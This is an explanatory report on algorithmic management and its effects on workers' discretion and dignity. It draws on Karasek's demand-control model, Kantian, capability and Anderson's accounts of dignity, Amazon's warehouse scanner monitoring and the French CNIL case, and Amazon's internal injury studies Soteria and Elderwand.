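# Algorithmic management and its effects on workers' dignity and discretion

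## What algorithmic management is, and what dignity and discretion mean at work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a human manager's work: assigning tasks, setting the pace, monitoring and scoring work, setting pay, and disciplining or dismissing workers. The software may learn from data or follow a few fixed rules. It is used in warehouses, ride-hailing apps, call centres, shops, hotels and factories, and the people it manages range from self-employed drivers to salaried consultants. Employers adopt it because it lets them coordinate large numbers of people cheaply and closely. The debate is about how it affects workers' discretion and dignity. Discretion is their room to decide how, when, in what order and at what pace to do the job. Dignity is their standing as people whose judgment, needs and objections count and who are more than a means to output. Some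 critics call a system "misaligned" when it meets its targets at workers' expense, though others dispute the label.

### From ride-hailing to ordinary workplaces

The term "algorithmic management" dates from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers and read 128 posts from drivers' online forums. A few managers in each city oversaw hundreds or thousands of drivers, who had little direct contact with anyone at the company. Three parts of the app did much of the managing. One matched drivers with passengers, another showed a map of the areas where high demand had pushed up fares, and a third tracked each driver's star rating and the share of trip requests the driver accepted. The paper defines algorithmic management as "software algorithms that assume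 managerial functions", together with the institutional arrangements that support them. Those arrangements matter as much as the code, because a low star rating costs drivers their access to the app only if the company sets a minimum average.

Lee and colleagues mentioned warehouse workers, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery drivers in their opening paragraph, but most later studies focused on platforms. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) brought together evidence from conventional employers as well. According to Wood's 2024 essay, *Algorithmic Management: From Technology to Politics and Theory*, fieldwork outside platforms still comes largely from warehouses, with a few studies of factories and shops.

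In ordinary workplaces the software seldom manages alone. Wood's *Algorithmic Management* (2021), a review for the European Commission, describes Percolata, a program that can fill a shop's rota by itself from forecasts of customer demand. The vendor reports that store managers often use the forecast to write the rota themselves. This is one reason why researchers disagree about what to count as algorithmic management. Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025) find no settled definition in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a review for the EU agency Eurofound. They include simple if-then rules alongside machine learning, since both can change working conditions. They also point out that the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers systems that only support a decision, which stops a firm from escaping the rules by having someone approve whatever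 the software proposes. A broad definition is more useful because it includes these systems too.

Firms timed and paced work long before algorithmic management. Around 1900 the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor timed manual workers with a stopwatch, broke their jobs into separate motions and had managers prescribe the quickest sequence. The assembly line then used machinery to set the pace. By the 1990s call centres were applying similar principles to conversation. A computer passed the next caller to whichever agent was free and logged how long each call took. The sociologists Phil Taylor and Peter Bain described the result in 1999 as "an assembly-line in the head", a phrase that Woodcock (2015) took up in an ethnography of a call centre. The description did not fit every call centre, however. In *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres*, Taylor, Mulvey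 and colleagues compared nine workflows in two centres and rejected the idea that all call centres are alike, even though they share the same basic technology.

Kellogg and colleagues see four differences between these older forms of control and the newer software. The software records more, including location, movement and tone of voice. It responds immediately, whereas a yearly appraisal might come months after the event. It can use input from several parties, such as customers, and adjust what each sees. It is also harder to understand, partly because employers keep the rules secret and partly because even specialists cannot understand some machine-learning models.

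### The functions that software can take over

The table splits a manager's job into five functions and matches each to one or more of the mechanisms in Kellogg and colleagues' review. Kellogg and colleagues use three headings (direction, evaluation and discipline), taken from the economist Richard Edwards, and place recording under evaluation and rewarding under discipline. Treating monitoring and pay as separate functions helps because a firm can record workers' activity without scoring it, and can score it without changing their pay.

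| Function | What the software does | Mechanism in Kellogg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Picks the next task, its order and its time limit, or narrows the options a worker sees | Recommending, restricting |
| Monitor | Logs actions, location, speech or keystrokes | Recording |
| Evaluate | Turns the log, or customers' ratings, into a score, a rank or a forecast | Rating |
| Pay | Adjusts money, or access to better shifts and more work | Rewarding |
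| Discipline | Prompts a warning, withholds work or removes the worker | Replacing |

Software that directs work can help the people it guides. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning to decide which messages to answer first. In its model, the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid. With those messages at the front of the queue, the wait for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39. Kellogg and colleagues also describe a telecommunications firm whose salespeople had to follow a model's advice on which customers to pursue. The salespeople earned commission, often thought the advice was wrong, and could not see what it was based on. They complied only superficially, and the firm eventually fired many of them.

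The five functions are easier to see in a single working day. Marta is an invented picker, a worker who collects items for orders in a large warehouse. Her bonus is also invented, but the rest of her day comes from warehouse studies reviewed by Wood and by Kellogg and colleagues. A single warehouse may not do everything described here.

At six in the morning Marta scans her badge with a handheld scanner. Its screen shows her an item, a shelf and a route. She could not plan the route herself, because the warehouse puts goods wherever there is space and only the software has the full map. She has about a minute. She scans the item, places it in a box on her trolley, scans the box, and the next shelf appears. The scan that ends one task also records how long it took, so the software uses the same scan to direct her and to monitor her.

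A little after nine, an item is missing from its bin, and the picker spends three minutes looking for it in the bins on either side. The system records three minutes without a pick. Her rate for the hour falls to 88 percent of the target, which the firm bases on rates its pickers reached earlier, and she drops in the ranking of everyone on the shift. No person has evaluated her work yet. Then a supervisor arrives with a printout and asks her to work a bit harder. She explains about the missing item. He is sympathetic, but he can't change the figure, and a large part of his job is to find the people at the bottom of the list. That evening the software calculates the bonuses, and she misses hers. The next morning a text message cancels her shift because of the previous day's numbers.

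The supervisor's role here is realistic. Wood found that outside platforms, a person usually delivers the discipline and can in principle overrule the system. But like Marta, the supervisor has lost much of the opportunity to use his own judgment.

### Discretion and the demand-control model

Marta still has some choices. She can walk faster or slower and decide how long to look for a missing item, although slowing down or continuing to look hurts her score. The standard theory of why such choices matter for health comes from the American sociologist Robert Karasek. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979), he argued that earlier research had gone wrong by studying workload and control separately. His term for control, "decision latitude", covers both authority over decisions and the chance to use and develop skill. Discretion, as used here, is close to authority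 over decisions.

He proposed that demands such as a heavy workload or conflicting instructions put a person into a state of readiness to act. Latitude determines whether the person can act on it, for example by reordering the work or trying another method. When latitude is lacking, the unused energy turns into mental strain. Combining high or low demands with high or low latitude gives four kinds of job.

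| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Low latitude** | Passive job | High-strain job |
| **High latitude** | Low-strain job | Active job |

Karasek thought that his theory best matched a simple rule, that strain equals demands minus latitude, though he conceded that his data probably could not settle the exact form. As a made-up example on a ten-point scale, suppose that a head chef on a busy night faces demands of 8 with latitude of 7, a difference of 1. Marta faces the same demands with latitude of 2, a difference of 6. If her employer raises the target by a point and takes away a point of latitude, the difference becomes 8. Software that sets a faster pace and also fixes the order of work therefore raises strain in two ways. Under the model, active jobs should also lead people to develop new skills and habits, on and off the job, while passive jobs should dull their general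 capacity to solve problems.

Karasek tested the model on national surveys of working men. The American survey questioned 950 men in 1972, and the Swedish one drew on a sample of about one adult in a thousand, whose members answered in 1968 and again in 1974. Demands and latitude were only weakly correlated (0.11 in the American data and 0.25 in the Swedish), so many men had jobs that were high in one and low in the other. In both countries, men who had heavy demands and low latitude tended to report more mental strain and job dissatisfaction. Karasek concluded that a firm could reduce strain by giving workers more say over how they meet their workload, without cutting the workload itself, which its output probably depends on. This conclusion bears directly on software that manages workers.

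It is less clear how far to trust this. Karasek left women out because, he argued, housework complicated the link between job and mental state, and the surveys describe the economy of half a century ago. Later tests have also been mixed, and *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model* (2010), a review of that literature, describes most of the research as inconsistent. Part of the problem is that the model can be read in two ways. If strain is simply demands minus control, a little more discretion helps as much in a slow job as in a frantic one. If control acts as a buffer, which the 2010 review treats as the key idea, discretion should help most where demands are heaviest, and that pattern is harder to find in survey data. The model does at least suit the kind of stress at issue. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work of the International Labour Organization, describes it as a model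 for stressors that are chronic, not immediately life-threatening, and produced by decisions within organisations, and a pick rate meets all three conditions.

### Three accounts of dignity

Strain is a health problem, but a healthy worker could still have a complaint about how her employer treats her. Philosophers disagree about what that complaint is.

**Respect for persons.** Immanuel Kant held, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), that things have a price while persons have a dignity, and that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Kant accepts that employers use workers as a means, so long as they also treat them as people with reasons and purposes of their own. On this account, the slow hour in Marta's record does not in itself wrong her, but she is wronged when she has a good reason for it and nobody with any power over the record has to listen. Lamers,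 Meijerink and colleagues (2022), in *A Capability Approach to worker dignity under Algorithmic Management*, find that most criticism of algorithmic management is Kantian in this way, whether or not the critics mention Kant, because it objects to turning people into data and using them as instruments. Hidden nudges are also objectionable on this account, since they steer a worker's choice while leaving her to think that it was her own. It is hard to say when an employer has crossed from "as a means" to "merely as a means", and two Kantians could easily disagree about a strict target that the firm has explained and the workers have accepted.

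**Capabilities.** Lamers and colleagues want to add the idea of capabilities, from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something that one has reason to value, such as learning a skill, earning a decent living, meeting colleagues or taking pride in a job. The framework treats management software as a resource. Whether workers can turn it into such opportunities depends on their skills, their social position and the law around them, so two people under one system may fare quite differently. On this view, software violates dignity when it takes opportunities away, as random storage does in Marta's warehouse by making anything she might learn about the building useless. Software can also promote dignity. Efficient matching can spare a driver long waits between fares, and a record of good ratings can let a freelancer charge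 more.

Lamers and colleagues leave it to workers to say what a good working life contains, rather than setting a fixed list of capabilities. This respects workers' judgment, but Sen himself worried about relying on what people say they want, because those who have long had little tend to stop asking for more. The paper is purely conceptual and offers no data on how often software helps or harms in these ways.

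**Freedom from arbitrary power.** The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Private Government* (2017), compares the firm to a state. Employers issue orders and back them with sanctions, and in most American workplaces workers have no say in the rules and no right to an explanation. Anderson accepts that firms need managers and hierarchy. She objects to power that is not accountable to the people under it, and on this view workers are wronged even when nobody abuses that power. If a kind warehouse manager could cancel Marta's shifts without giving a reason but never does, she still depends on the manager's goodwill. Anderson identifies four protections: the ability to leave, the rule of law, rights that no employer may override, and a voice in how the firm is governed.

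Defenders of the software argue that it might make power at work less arbitrary, because a program applies one rule to everybody while a human foreman plays favourites. This is a real advantage for anyone who has had a bad foreman. But Anderson uses "arbitrary" to mean unaccountable, and a rule can be consistent even when the people under it can neither see it nor contest it. Whether the firm's power over Marta is arbitrary in this sense depends on whether she can find out how it set her target and get somebody to change it when it is wrong.

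The accounts lead to different judgments when a firm fixes some problems but not others. Suppose the warehouse publishes its method for setting targets, agrees the targets with elected staff representatives, and lets a supervisor correct the record when a bin is empty. That would resolve most of Anderson's complaint and much of Kant's. Marta would still spend the day fetching objects in the order a screen dictates, and on the capability account that may be the larger loss. A freelance designer on an online platform may be in the opposite position, with absorbing, varied work but a client list that the platform can take away overnight.

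### How researchers measure these things

Researchers mostly measure autonomy by asking workers about it. Karasek's American scale used questions about whether the job allows freedom, whether people make their own decisions and whether they have a say in what happens. He combined these with questions about skill, and he recommended that later studies separate aspects such as the organisation of tasks and the timing of work. This is sound advice for studying software, because a system may control a worker's pace completely while leaving their method alone, and an average score would hide that difference.

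Surveillance includes both what the employer collects and how closely watched workers feel. Riso and colleagues describe a 2024 OECD survey that covers what employers collect. It asked 6,047 managers in six countries whether they had software that tracks such things as working speed, location or the tone of messages. Only workers can report how closely watched they feel. Kellogg and colleagues note that many workers do not know what data their employer gathers, so that feeling need not match what is collected.

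Researchers also use questionnaires to measure perceived respect, which is how far workers feel that others value them and take them seriously. In a widely used set of items that the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt published in 2001, respondents report whether the person who made a decision treated them politely, with dignity and with respect. The wording assumes that a person made the decision, so when a scheduling system cancels a shift by text message, it is not obvious whom the respondent should have in mind.

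Output data can conflict with what workers report, even though the data look firmer and employers have far more of them. One reason is that the two measure different things. If Karasek is right, two warehouses with the same pick rate can produce very different amounts of strain, so good output figures do not refute a report of misery. Output data are also incomplete, as Marta's three minutes show. Staff turnover can distort both measures, because when the people who find a system unbearable resign, average output and average satisfaction may rise among those who stay, though nobody's job has improved.

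Self-reports also have weaknesses. Karasek compared Swedish workers' descriptions of their jobs with official evaluators' ratings and found reassuring correlations of 0.69 in 1968 and 0.64 in 1974. But the evaluators were rating how much education an occupation required, so the comparison supports the skill half of his measure more than the half about making decisions. He also acknowledged that a worker who calls a job demanding is probably reporting some stress along with the workload.

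Survey answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Riso and colleagues compare recent surveys on algorithmic management and find that they measure overlapping but different things. The European Working Conditions Survey of 2024 has a question on the extent to which a computer program allocates a worker's tasks, while a European Commission survey from about the same time covers automatic systems "with little or no human input". A picker whose supervisor reads out the software's instructions might reasonably report being managed by software in the first survey but not in the second.

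## Amazon's warehouse scanners: measured pace, idle time and the French privacy case

Amazon's warehouses are the closest real counterpart to Marta's day. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), an ethnography of American sites, gives a detailed account from the workers' side. From September 2020, Cheon followed three online communities run by Amazon workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord, for about two years. She also interviewed 16 workers, none of them managers and each from a different warehouse, for 81 minutes on average.

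Cheon never worked in a warehouse or observed one from inside, partly because an agreement with Amazon would have restricted what she could report. Many workers she approached turned her down, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements and others because they suspected she worked for the company. People who discuss their jobs online and then agree to an interview may well be more aggrieved than their colleagues, so the study is better evidence of how the system operates than of how many workers mind it.

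### From a scan to a warning

Items, shelves, containers and workstations carry barcodes, and so do workers' badges. Each worker scans their badge at the start of a shift, which links everything the scanner records afterwards to them. The timed scans that follow, like Marta's, show who handled what, where and when. Amazon needs much of this data anyway to track its stock.

The scanners measure each worker's rate, which is the number of units handled in an hour, and idle time, which is the time when no scan arrives. American warehouses call idle time "time off task". According to posts in online communities, the standard for newly hired pickers is just over 200 units an hour, or about 18 seconds per item, and the standard in peak season is 420, or less than 9 seconds per item.

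Suppose a new picker has a target of 200 items an hour and meets it exactly, picking one every 18 seconds, until a conveyor stops for six minutes. She picks 180 items that hour, 90 percent of her target. The log also contains a six-minute gap, which looks the same as a six-minute chat with a colleague. To bring her average back up to the target, she would have to pick 220 items in the next hour, or one about every 16 seconds.

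A monitor at the workstation shows workers their own rate, which fluctuates all day. Managers can follow each person's figures live on a laptop in the Associate Development and Performance Tracker. The logs also allow comparisons, and one interviewee who had worked with them gave the example of an aisle whose pickers were 10 percent slower. When a scanner has been idle for more than three to five minutes, the worker must explain the gap. The manager may accept the explanation or give a verbal warning, which can lead to further discipline. According to the same interviewee, more than two hours of recorded idle time leads to instant dismissal. Workers can also be fired for missing the rate, and another interviewee said that managers treated even 99.6 percent of it as underperformance unless they accepted the worker's excuse.

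Only four kinds of work, which workers call direct tasks, have a rate: receiving goods, stowing them on shelves, picking and packing. Restocking stations, clearing away empty containers and training new colleagues produce few or no scans, so somebody has to enter a code by hand to explain the gap. An interviewee who trained others said that without the code she would appear to be doing nothing.

Amazon did not explain all this to everyone. Some interviewees did not realize the company was timing them until a manager quoted their rate. They then turned to Google or the online communities to learn how the timing worked. Some American states now have laws on disclosing such quotas.

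### Where the record and the work diverge

Nearly all the interviewees said the record was often wrong. Scanners log people out in the middle of a task, and when a conveyor stops, the missed units count against the worker beside it. One worker said he could lose an hour on his record for clocking out a minute late. Others objected that even when the equipment works, a popcorn machine counts the same as a chocolate bar. One interviewee said that a 15-minute break also counts towards the rate, so a picker with a target of 200 units an hour who takes one has 50 units to make up during the rest of the shift.

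Managers can correct these errors. Workers call it "bridging" when they explain a gap so that a manager can clear it. Cheon and Erickson call the manager a "context prober", who checks whether a low figure has an innocent cause. In the usual picture of algorithmic management, by contrast, the software pushes human managers aside. Research on ride-hailing also found that drivers reported having more control over people than over the machine, whereas the warehouse workers found the scanners fairly predictable and the managers less so.

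The system once recorded one interviewee as having been on break for an hour when they had been working. The manager believed the worker, who credited their good relationship and said that such an error could cause trouble for other people. Another interviewee said that managers also edit the records for their own benefit, moving hours around so that their team's throughput does not look bad. The warehouse has managers who can listen to workers and change the records, as critics of automated discipline often ask, but whether they listen depends on their goodwill. Anderson objects to this kind of dependence.

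### Being treated as a number

Amazon surveys workers when they log in, and one question is whether their manager treats them "more like a number than a person". The question is weak evidence for Cheon and Erickson's view that the experience is nearly universal, because a company might well ask about a problem it believes to be rare, and their study has no figures for the answers. The study's interviews are better evidence because they show what workers mean by the phrase.

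Part of the problem is that workers constantly see a figure they know to be unreliable. One woman said the rate in the corner of her screen put too much pressure on a single number. Workers also complain that in any conversation with a manager, the number comes before the reasons behind it. Their requests were modest. One wanted managers and the personnel department to be understanding and to treat workers as people.

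Two interviewees had used the data to oversee other workers. One, who had helped to manage the picking process, found that on busy days she stopped thinking of her colleagues as people and calculated how high a rate she could get out of the shift. Sometimes she sent someone to pick for ten hours and forgot to say hello. She disliked this and tried to balance people's days, but kept falling back into it under pressure. The other said that after enough time with the logs he no longer cared who was behind a slow figure. Neither seems naturally callous, which suggests that heavy workloads and a screen full of rates cause some of the disrespect by themselves. Training managers in courtesy would probably leave much of the problem in place if a firm did that alone.

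### Work games

Workers also manipulate the figures, using what they call tricks. A picker who gets a route with long walks between items can log out of the scanner for five minutes. The system gives the route to somebody else, and the picker logs back in and hopes for a better one. One interviewee printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them from a single spot instead of walking back and forth as the software directed. Another, with ten copies of the same book to stow, scanned a book and the shelf ten times in a row and then shelved them all in one pile. A friend at the next station can also stow one item on an absent worker's scanner, which resets the clock before the gap becomes suspicious.

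To explain why people put such effort into this, Cheon and Erickson borrow the idea of "work games" from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who studied factory workers while working alongside them in the 1970s. His colleagues earned a bonus for exceeding a quota, and they made a game of beating it. The game made dull work absorbing, and Burawoy noticed that he got caught up in it too. It also raised the factory's output. In his view, people who play such a game accept its rules, so playing leads them to consent to a system that profits from their effort.

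Cheon and Erickson classify workers' tricks by how far the worker still accepts the system's targets. They call most of them active consenting resistance, because the worker outwits the software but still pursues a high rate or a clean idle-time record. Sitting on a case of bottled water while keeping up the rate is passive consenting resistance, since it breaks a rule without challenging the target. Clocking in from elsewhere with a false GPS location is non-consenting, because the worker avoids the system altogether.

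The tricks restore some discretion over the order and pace of work, but "consent" seems a strong word for how workers otherwise go along with the system. The factory workers Burawoy studied earned more when they won, and he argued that consent, more than fear, governed the factory. The Amazon interviewees mostly won a few minutes' rest or a shift without an awkward conversation, and the woman who printed barcodes said she did it because she worried about her rate. People who might lose their jobs for falling behind may play along without accepting much. Cheon and Erickson also found little collective resistance. Workers swapped tips online but rarely talked at work, where fast-paced tasks and separate stations keep them apart.

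### The French regulator's objections

In France the dispute was about privacy law. After press reports, the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected the offices and two warehouses of Amazon France Logistique in November 2019. It also received several complaints from employees. On 27 December 2023 it fined the company €32 million. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator accepted that Amazon's business could justify the scanners, but objected to three indicators that Amazon calculated from the scans and to how long the company kept the data.

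The "Stow Machine Gun" indicator signalled an error when a worker stowing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" signalled that a scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more. "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions lasting one to ten minutes.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Amazon relied on "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if the company needs the data for a proper purpose and the person's rights do not outweigh that purpose. The CNIL agreed that quality and safety were proper purposes but held that the indicators went too far, because Amazon already had many other real-time figures. The first indicator let the company monitor every act of stowing to the nearest second, and the other two meant that workers might have to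 justify any pause, however short.

The CNIL objected to the storage under a separate rule, data minimisation, which limits a company to the data its purposes require. Amazon kept every worker's scan data and the resulting indicators for 31 days, and used them to help or reassign people, plan shifts and assess staff each week. The CNIL found that none of these uses needed a month of detailed data. Supervisors can use live figures to help a struggling worker, and weekly assessments can rely on weekly totals.

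In setting the fine, the regulator considered that the monitoring was continuous and covered several thousand people. It also considered that the pressure on them contributed directly to Amazon's earnings and gave it an advantage over competitors. The case included other breaches as well. Until April 2020, for example, Amazon had not made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it collected their data.

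### The Council of State's ruling

Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025, the court cleared all three indicators and cut the fine to €15 million, according to PPC Land, a trade news site that quotes the judgment at length. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, now also lists the lower fine.

The court assessed each indicator by its effect on the worker. It found that the 1.25-second signal was meant to identify handling and storage errors so that staff could correct them. The signal did not require anyone to work at a particular speed, and it applied to only one of the four direct tasks. The court considered the idle-time indicator proportionate because it ignored pauses of ten minutes or less and did not affect legally guaranteed breaks. The court described the latency indicator as covering only the moments just before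 and after a scheduled break, and thought this too narrow to be excessive.

The CNIL had described that last indicator differently, as part of a system that could monitor any interruption of a direct task. The table compares both descriptions with the American workers' account.

| Event | American workers' account | France, as the CNIL described it | France, as the Council described it |
|---|---|---|---|
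| Scanner silent for six minutes in mid-task | Worker has to explain | Latency indicator | No indicator |
| Scanner silent for twelve minutes in mid-task | Worker has to explain | Idle-time indicator | Idle-time indicator |
| Last scan three minutes before a scheduled break | Gap counts as part of the break | Latency indicator | Latency indicator |
| Two items stowed one second apart | Improves the worker's figures | Stow Machine Gun indicator | Stow Machine Gun indicator |

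On the Council's description, the picker whose conveyor stopped for six minutes would have nothing to justify, although her hourly rate would still drop.

The CNIL objected to the constant timing of workers, since software has to time every gap between scans to signal one of 1.25 seconds. The court looked instead at which gaps the software reported and what followed. Its approach is partly persuasive, because a warehouse that tracks its stock by barcode will have the scan times however it uses them. The weakness is that the court's reported reasoning considers each indicator separately, while a worker is subject to all of them at once, along with the hourly rate.

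Amazon lost on data storage because it could not show why it needed each indicator for the full 31 days. The GDPR requires a company to prove that it keeps no more data than it needs. The court called this "serious negligence" and treated it as the main justification for the remaining €15 million of the fine.

The ruling, reported as a victory for Amazon, concerns personal data, so it does not settle whether the targets are fair or whether a worker can contest a warning. Because the court relied on the ten-minute threshold, its reasoning would offer much less support for the American practice of questioning workers after three to five minutes.

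### What Amazon says the indicators are for

In response to the fine, Amazon called warehouse management systems an industry standard and said that the CNIL had its facts wrong. It presented the 1.25-second indicator as a check on quality and safety, meant to ensure that workers take enough time to inspect each parcel and adopt a good posture when reaching or twisting. *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary, reports that Amazon chose that number because storing an item takes several actions, so anyone who does it faster has probably made a mistake or taken a risk.

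The error-checking half of this is plausible. One scan every 1.25 seconds is 2,880 an hour, far above any rate the American workers mention. An indicator set at that level is more likely to flag someone scanning a pile of identical books than someone working hard. For the same reason, it does little for safety. A person handling 420 items an hour, with less than nine seconds for each, could reach and twist for a whole shift without setting it off. The pressure to hurry comes from the hourly rate, and Amazon's own injury studies are more informative about its effects.

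Amazon described idle time as a way to spot serious failures in the supply chain, and a long gap in scanning can mean that something has broken. But finding a fault only requires knowing which station has stopped scanning, so there is no obvious need for a month of idle minutes under each worker's name. The CNIL found that Amazon also used the scanner data to assess employees every week. The American interviewees say that when scanning stops in their warehouses, a manager comes to ask what the worker was doing. Their accounts cannot establish what French supervisors do, since the thresholds and the labour law differ. They do show how easily managers can treat a possible sign of equipment failure as evidence about a worker when the same barcode log covers both.

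During the French proceedings, Amazon offered to drop the 1.25-second indicator and to raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. The offer suggests that the warehouses could run without such close monitoring, though companies make concessions to regulators for many reasons. Since the Council's ruling, Amazon no longer has a reason under French privacy law to make either change.

### Monitoring in 2026

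Documents that came to light through a Canadian labour dispute show that Amazon also monitors its workforce collectively. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) reports that a model called Atlas combines "hundreds of data points" on workers, their behaviour and their workplace to measure unrest at each site worldwide and forecast where workers are likely to organise. The article is openly hostile to Amazon, but it draws on the company's internal "employee relations" documents.

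Those documents came out of a dispute with Unifor, a Canadian union. In 2025 British Columbia's Labour Relations Board certified the union at a warehouse near Vancouver after finding that Amazon had broadly interfered in the organising drive. It was the second certified union at an Amazon site in North America. Cheon and Erickson had already suggested that the company's monitoring of union activity might help explain why the workers they studied resisted alone.

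Unlike the scanner, Atlas does not tell workers which shelf to visit next, but it affects their discretion indirectly. Workers who think a target is unreasonable can work around it individually, as the interviewees did, or organise to change it. Atlas's forecasts of unrest give the company time to respond before workers organise. Workers do not see these forecasts, so they cannot correct them, as they sometimes can with a gap in the scanner log.

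Amazon has had less success with software that takes over other parts of a manager's job. In August 2026, Fadilpasic reported in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* that a new AI scheduling system had not worked as intended and had caused trouble with managers.

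## Amazon's own injury studies: what the company learned about speed and harm

The French dispute concerned privacy, so neither the CNIL nor the court had to decide whether Amazon's pace of work injures people. Amazon's own staff began to study that question in 2020. The majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) described the studies in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report written under the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of Amazon.

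The staff learned of the two main studies, Project Soteria and Project Elderwand, from testimony in a Washington State safety case against the company. They asked for documents by name and received eight. Amazon supplied no emails and none of the data behind the studies, so the staff could reconstruct the findings but not check them. They also interviewed 135 workers who had come forward. Amazon objected that this was about 0.018 percent of its American front-line workforce. The objection somewhat weakens the report's general picture of warehouse life, but it matters much less for the account of the studies, which relies mainly on Amazon's own documents.

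### Project Soteria and the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, the injury rate at Amazon's warehouses fell 40 percent below its 2019 level. The company had just changed several rules because of COVID-19. In early March it stopped monitoring workers' rates and let them take unlimited unpaid time off until 1 May. Two weeks later, it paused the automatic system that sends written warnings to the slowest workers. These changes created a natural experiment, and Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why injuries had fallen and how to keep them down.

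The team analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including staffing, order volume and disciplinary history. Injuries correlated most strongly with a site's order volume, the number of items each worker handled per hour and the total weight they lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk doubled after a first warning for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. For an average full-time employee, 15 extra hours of time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent. Idle time rose once managers stopped monitoring rates. The team thought workers were using it to break up long spells at high speed, so the gaps that managers normally question may have been protecting them.

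However, demand and staffing also changed during the pandemic, and the team had to separate their effects statistically from those of the rule changes. Some workers may have received warnings because they were already in pain and had slowed down. Others may have used the extra leave to rest a sore back at home without reporting it. Austin Nichols, a member of another Amazon research team, later testified that Soteria had not controlled for confounding factors, and he disputed that the pause in discipline had reduced injuries.

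The Soteria team asked leaders to keep the pause while it continued its research, and to test more generous time off at some sites. The leaders refused both requests. According to the team's August 2020 report, they wanted "more granular recommendations" that would cut injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. The committee never saw the leaders' own explanation, so this reason is second-hand. Amazon now calls Soteria "analytically unsound", but that criticism came from a 2022 review, and the committee found no sign that leaders doubted the method when they refused the proposals.

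Amazon accepted one smaller change the team had suggested. When it resumed speed discipline in October 2020, it warned the slowest 3 percent of workers instead of the slowest 5 percent. It later returned to 5 percent.

Soteria's aim was changing too. In the August report, the team also calculated how fast people could work without more of them getting hurt. For pickers at robotic sites, where machines bring shelves to a worker at a fixed station, it arrived at 341 items an hour, up from 282. Keeping injuries level at that speed would have required full staffing, an increase of more than 600 percent in unpaid time off, and far more written warnings, even though the team had just linked warnings to injuries. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

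A later pilot suggests that making the work safer may reduce output less than the leaders feared. At a Washington warehouse between April and June 2021, the team moved pickers to a different task for at least a quarter of their shift. Musculoskeletal disorders, which are strains and sprains from repetitive movement, awkward postures or heavy lifting, fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. The pilot covered only one site for three months, so the result needed repeating. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but it gave the committee no evidence connecting that to the pilot.

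### The frailty hypothesis

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new set of shelves reached a worker at a robotic site. Amazon's vice president for workplace health and safety had a group called Core AI review the team's analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury, and reported that people who averaged 250 items an hour had close to half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers had more "frailty", meaning a higher inherent likelihood of injury. On Core AI's advice, Amazon dropped the proposed gap.

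Both teams could be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robust picker handles 250 items an hour and has a 4 percent annual risk of injury, while a frail one handles 100 and has an 8 percent risk. Slowing the robots might bring the robust picker down to 200 items and 3 percent, and the frail one to 80 items and 6 percent. The faster picker is safer at both robot speeds, yet slowing the robots prevents a quarter of the injuries. A manager therefore cannot predict what will happen if everyone speeds up by comparing fast workers with slow ones.

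Core AI acknowledged some of these problems. It knew workers' actual speeds but not their targets, and noted that a high target might make people rush. It also could not follow individuals over time, so it could not identify those who were slow because they were already hurt. One man told the committee that he picked 212 items an hour before a shoulder injury and could manage only 55 afterward. The committee's staff rejected the frailty hypothesis as an explanation for Amazon's injury rate, but conceded that they could not properly assess either team's statistics without the data.

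Amazon instead tested holding safety "huddles" more often for recent hires. In these short compulsory meetings, workers watch videos on topics such as lifting and stretching. The company concluded that the extra huddles reduced musculoskeletal disorders. Workers told the committee that nobody could lift as the videos instruct and still meet the rate, so they lacked the discretion to use the safer method even though they knew it.

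### Project Elderwand and the 1,940 limit

Elderwand, which began around 2021, looked more narrowly at how often a picker at a robotic site can repeat the same movement before the risk to the lower back exceeds the recommended level. The team put the threshold between 1,690 and 1,940 movements in a ten-hour shift and proposed the higher figure as a limit. Spread over ten hours, 1,940 movements is 194 an hour, or one every 18.6 seconds. The committee allowed for an hour of breaks and arrived at about 216 an hour, and the table also assumes nine working hours.

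| | Items per shift | Items per working hour | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderwand's proposed limit | 1,940 | 216 | 16.7 |
| Average picker in the study | 2,398 | 266 | 13.5 |
| Some sites | Over 3,000 | Over 333 | Under 10.8 |
| Target that several pickers reported to the committee | 3,150 | 350 | 10.3 |

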